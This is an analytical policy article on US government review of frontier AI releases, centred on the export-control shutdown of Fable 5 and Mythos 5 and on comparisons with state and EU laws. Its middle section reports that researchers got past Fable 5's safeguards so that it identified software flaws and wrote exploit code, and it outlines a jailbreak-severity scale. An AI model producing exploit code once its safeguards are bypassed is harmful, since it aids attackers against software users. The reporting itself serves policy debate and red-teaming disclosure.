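The difference can delay public release by weeks. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 September and officials use all 30 days. If the period ran up to public release, everyone could have the model on 1 October. Under the order's wording, only the trusted partners get it then. The public would get it on 13 October if the partner stage lasted 12 days, or on 3 December if it lasted 63 days, as the first stage of Project Glasswing did.

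The order leaves out most of what a release condition needs. It sets a maximum length for the government's review but no minimum, and it sets no length for the partner stage. It doesn't specify what happens if officials find that a model is dangerous, so a developer could hear alarming results and release the model anyway. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that helped people make biological weapons but was poor at breaking into computers.

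The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration could lawfully create such a requirement only under an existing statute, which the order did not use, or a new law from Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an existing power, export controls, to restrict a model that was already on sale.

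### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It could cover foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology there as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

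The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. By the marginal-risk test, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers,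 according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, defended the order, calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration was worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

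The government's case is stronger than it looks from the Amazon examples. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public. A flaw in those safeguards matters even if the first results it allows are harmless, because later ones might not be.

Anthropic replied that the hole was narrow. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow holes, so if one justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

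Based on the public evidence, Anthropic and the security leaders have the better argument. Although Anthropic was judging its own product, and its 12 June statement did not mention that the model had written code to exploit a flaw, the government published no evidence of its own.

The remedy was also a poor match for the danger, because a jailbreak works regardless of the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access.

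### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, but only for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that these "trusted partners" could have the model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, which had more safeguards but far more users.

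Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

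Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. The company reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the department's reason for pulling the model.

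The new classifier addresses concerns about one technique but does little to address concerns about the safeguards in general. Anthropic's commitments probably mattered more in the decision to lift the controls. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the 30 June letter cited them as the basis for that decision.

Lutnick's public explanations were too vague for another developer to work out whether its own model would pass. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the chance that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that he also wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

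Anthropic began drafting a public scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little skill and effort an attack then needs
- how easily other people could find the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. If the government had agreed to a threshold on a scale like this, both sides could have known in advance when a recall was justified. But comparisons with existing tools have a weakness, because the baseline changes with the market.

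### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited preview.

OpenAI's own rules would have allowed the launch. The company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases, but Altman's post makes clear that the government had asked for the limited start.

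OpenAI went along with the request but argued that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company expected cooperating to be the quickest way to a broad release, and hoped to help the administration design a repeatable process for later models.

On 8 July, 12 days into the preview of GPT-5.6, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the model publicly that month. The government did not publish a test that the model had to pass, or explain what it had learned in those 12 days.

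| Decision | Date in 2026 | What decided the date | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline | 12 June | An outside event, the report of a jailbreak | None |
| Mythos 5 returns for approved American organisations | 26 June | Commerce's judgement of the safeguards and of who would have access | None |
| GPT-5.6 starts in a limited preview | 26 June | A government request | None |
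| Fable 5 returns to everyone | 1 July | Anthropic's commitments, a new classifier and Commerce's view of diversion risk | None, though Anthropic published the classifier's success rate |
| GPT-5.6 gets approval for a broad launch | 8 July | Government approval | None |

None of these release dates depended on how much time had passed. The longest interruption was 19 days, shorter than the review the order allows, and the agencies had not yet finished the framework. Officials may well have applied a safety standard in private, and the new classifier suggests that they did in part. But developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen or contest a decision based on it, so for them, release depended on an official's agreement.

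### A framework that few people have read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not publish it or say when companies would start using it. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

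Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the rules limit employees' access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

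Officials learn more about what the public will get when they test a nearly finished model, but the developer then has little time to fix any problems they find. A developer that must freeze its model for the review can also fall behind a rival that is exempt.

The framework exempts open models, and its text reportedly rules out interpreting it as a restriction on them after release. Officials therefore get up to a month to review hosted models, which a company can quickly switch off, but the framework doesn't cover open models, whose release nobody can reverse. The government can't review GLM-5.3 or other Chinese models, but it could have invited American developers of open models to take part.

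Companies that attended the meetings could not scan or photograph the document and had to rely on memory. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no process for publicly disclosing incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published.

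Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies know what is in it (Fortune, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" in an earlier Fortune article (2026).

The government has good reason to hide the benchmark, because developers could tune their models to a public one and attackers could learn from it. Those risks aren't a reason to hide which companies must take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result.

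A lawsuit has revealed only a small part of the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described them as "very partly" revealing. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

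The testing centre, which now has "superintelligence" in its name and the initials CAISSI, has also been in trouble. It has no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems work. According to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press article carried in Spanish by América TeVé, officials have now asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or silence their findings, while others hope the change will bring the centre more attention and money.

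Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a separate accord in late September, which Trump called morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the main ones. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent board committee should aim to have met to review its compliance. These deadlines cover how companies oversee themselves, not when they may release a model.

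### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner makes the case in full for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he directs technology policy. The argument has four steps:

1. The order does not oblige any company to submit a model.
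2. The government has shown that it can take a model away from the public overnight, without published criteria.
3. A company that has watched this happen to a rival will agree to what the government asks, as OpenAI did two weeks later.
4. Government approval is therefore a condition of release in practice.

Writers on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice set up an involuntary system of prior approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

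The evidence for the third step is a single request to a single company. OpenAI might have agreed for other reasons, such as wanting a say in the framework, which its statement mentions. But Altman's post shows that the company would not have chosen the preview itself, and officials decided when it ended, so "licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. It is much harder to say whether later models also needed permission, because the government publishes neither the rules nor the reviews.

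Under a normal licensing system, applicants at least know the criteria and can appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the Fable order "the worst version" of licensing, because it came after the launch and followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

Secret criteria also leave room for favouritism. Conner imagines a government naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner shortly before an election and refusing the other's. Anthropic had reason to worry because the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its AI. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the Fable order was about safety or about crushing a company the administration disliked. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later suggests that dislike doesn't fully explain the order. But without published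 criteria the government can't show that dislike played no part, and some European lawmakers described its power to shut off access as a "kill switch".

The two sides disagree more about how the government should use this power than about whether it should have it. Anthropic's statement on the day of the shutdown supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. The Atlantic Council's article proposes such a process. The testing centre would evaluate models, and the export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from the centre. An emergency order would need evidence of broad, ongoing harm, would go to congressional committees within 48 hours and would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to describe the harm that Fable 5 was doing, which would have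 been difficult based on the public evidence.

### Laws that set duties instead of dates

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act let the developer choose the release date but list what it must have done by then. Whether a preview counts as a release depends on how each law defines "deployment" or "placing on the market."

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Besides the transparency report due by the day of deployment, it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. No official has to read or approve the report before release. After release, a developer must report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a leading developer's revenue.

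New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have set a safety standard, though a vague one, by banning the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

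The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after those developers' duties under the AI Act took effect. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold, which can be before training ends. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds and protect the model from theft.

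Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's safety and security before placing it on the market. They also promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable under criteria set in advance. Of the rules in force, this comes closest to making release depend on safety, but developers write the criteria and decide whether they have met them.

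| Rule | What the developer owes before release | Who chooses the date | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Nothing by law, but it can offer the government up to 30 days of access | The developer on paper, with officials deciding for GPT-5.6 | Framework finished in August 2026 |
| SB 53 | A public transparency report, with risk summaries from the largest developers | The developer | 1 January 2026 |
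| RAISE Act | Safety documents similar to California's | The developer | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notification, tests and risk reduction, plus a report to the AI Office from signatories | The developer, if it judges the risks acceptable | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

These laws are easier to plan for than the American framework, because any company can read them. SB 53 and the AI Act's duties for systemic risk also apply to models with open weights. Their weakness is that a developer can publish an alarming report and release the model the same day. The fear of embarrassment or lawsuits may stop a careful company, but it is less likely to stop one that is falling behind its competitors.

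The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer for refusing. The US Commerce Department had a similar effect on Fable 5 in one evening. The European procedure would almost certainly be slower, which is a serious drawback if a model is doing damage, but a public law sets out the grounds for using it.

Trump has also tried to override state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* notes that an earlier order told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. The firm expected California's to be among the targets. If that effort succeeds without a federal replacement, American developers will no longer have the published duties but will still be subject to the unpublished review. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in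 2026, would instead move oversight of the strongest models into a civilian-led federal framework.
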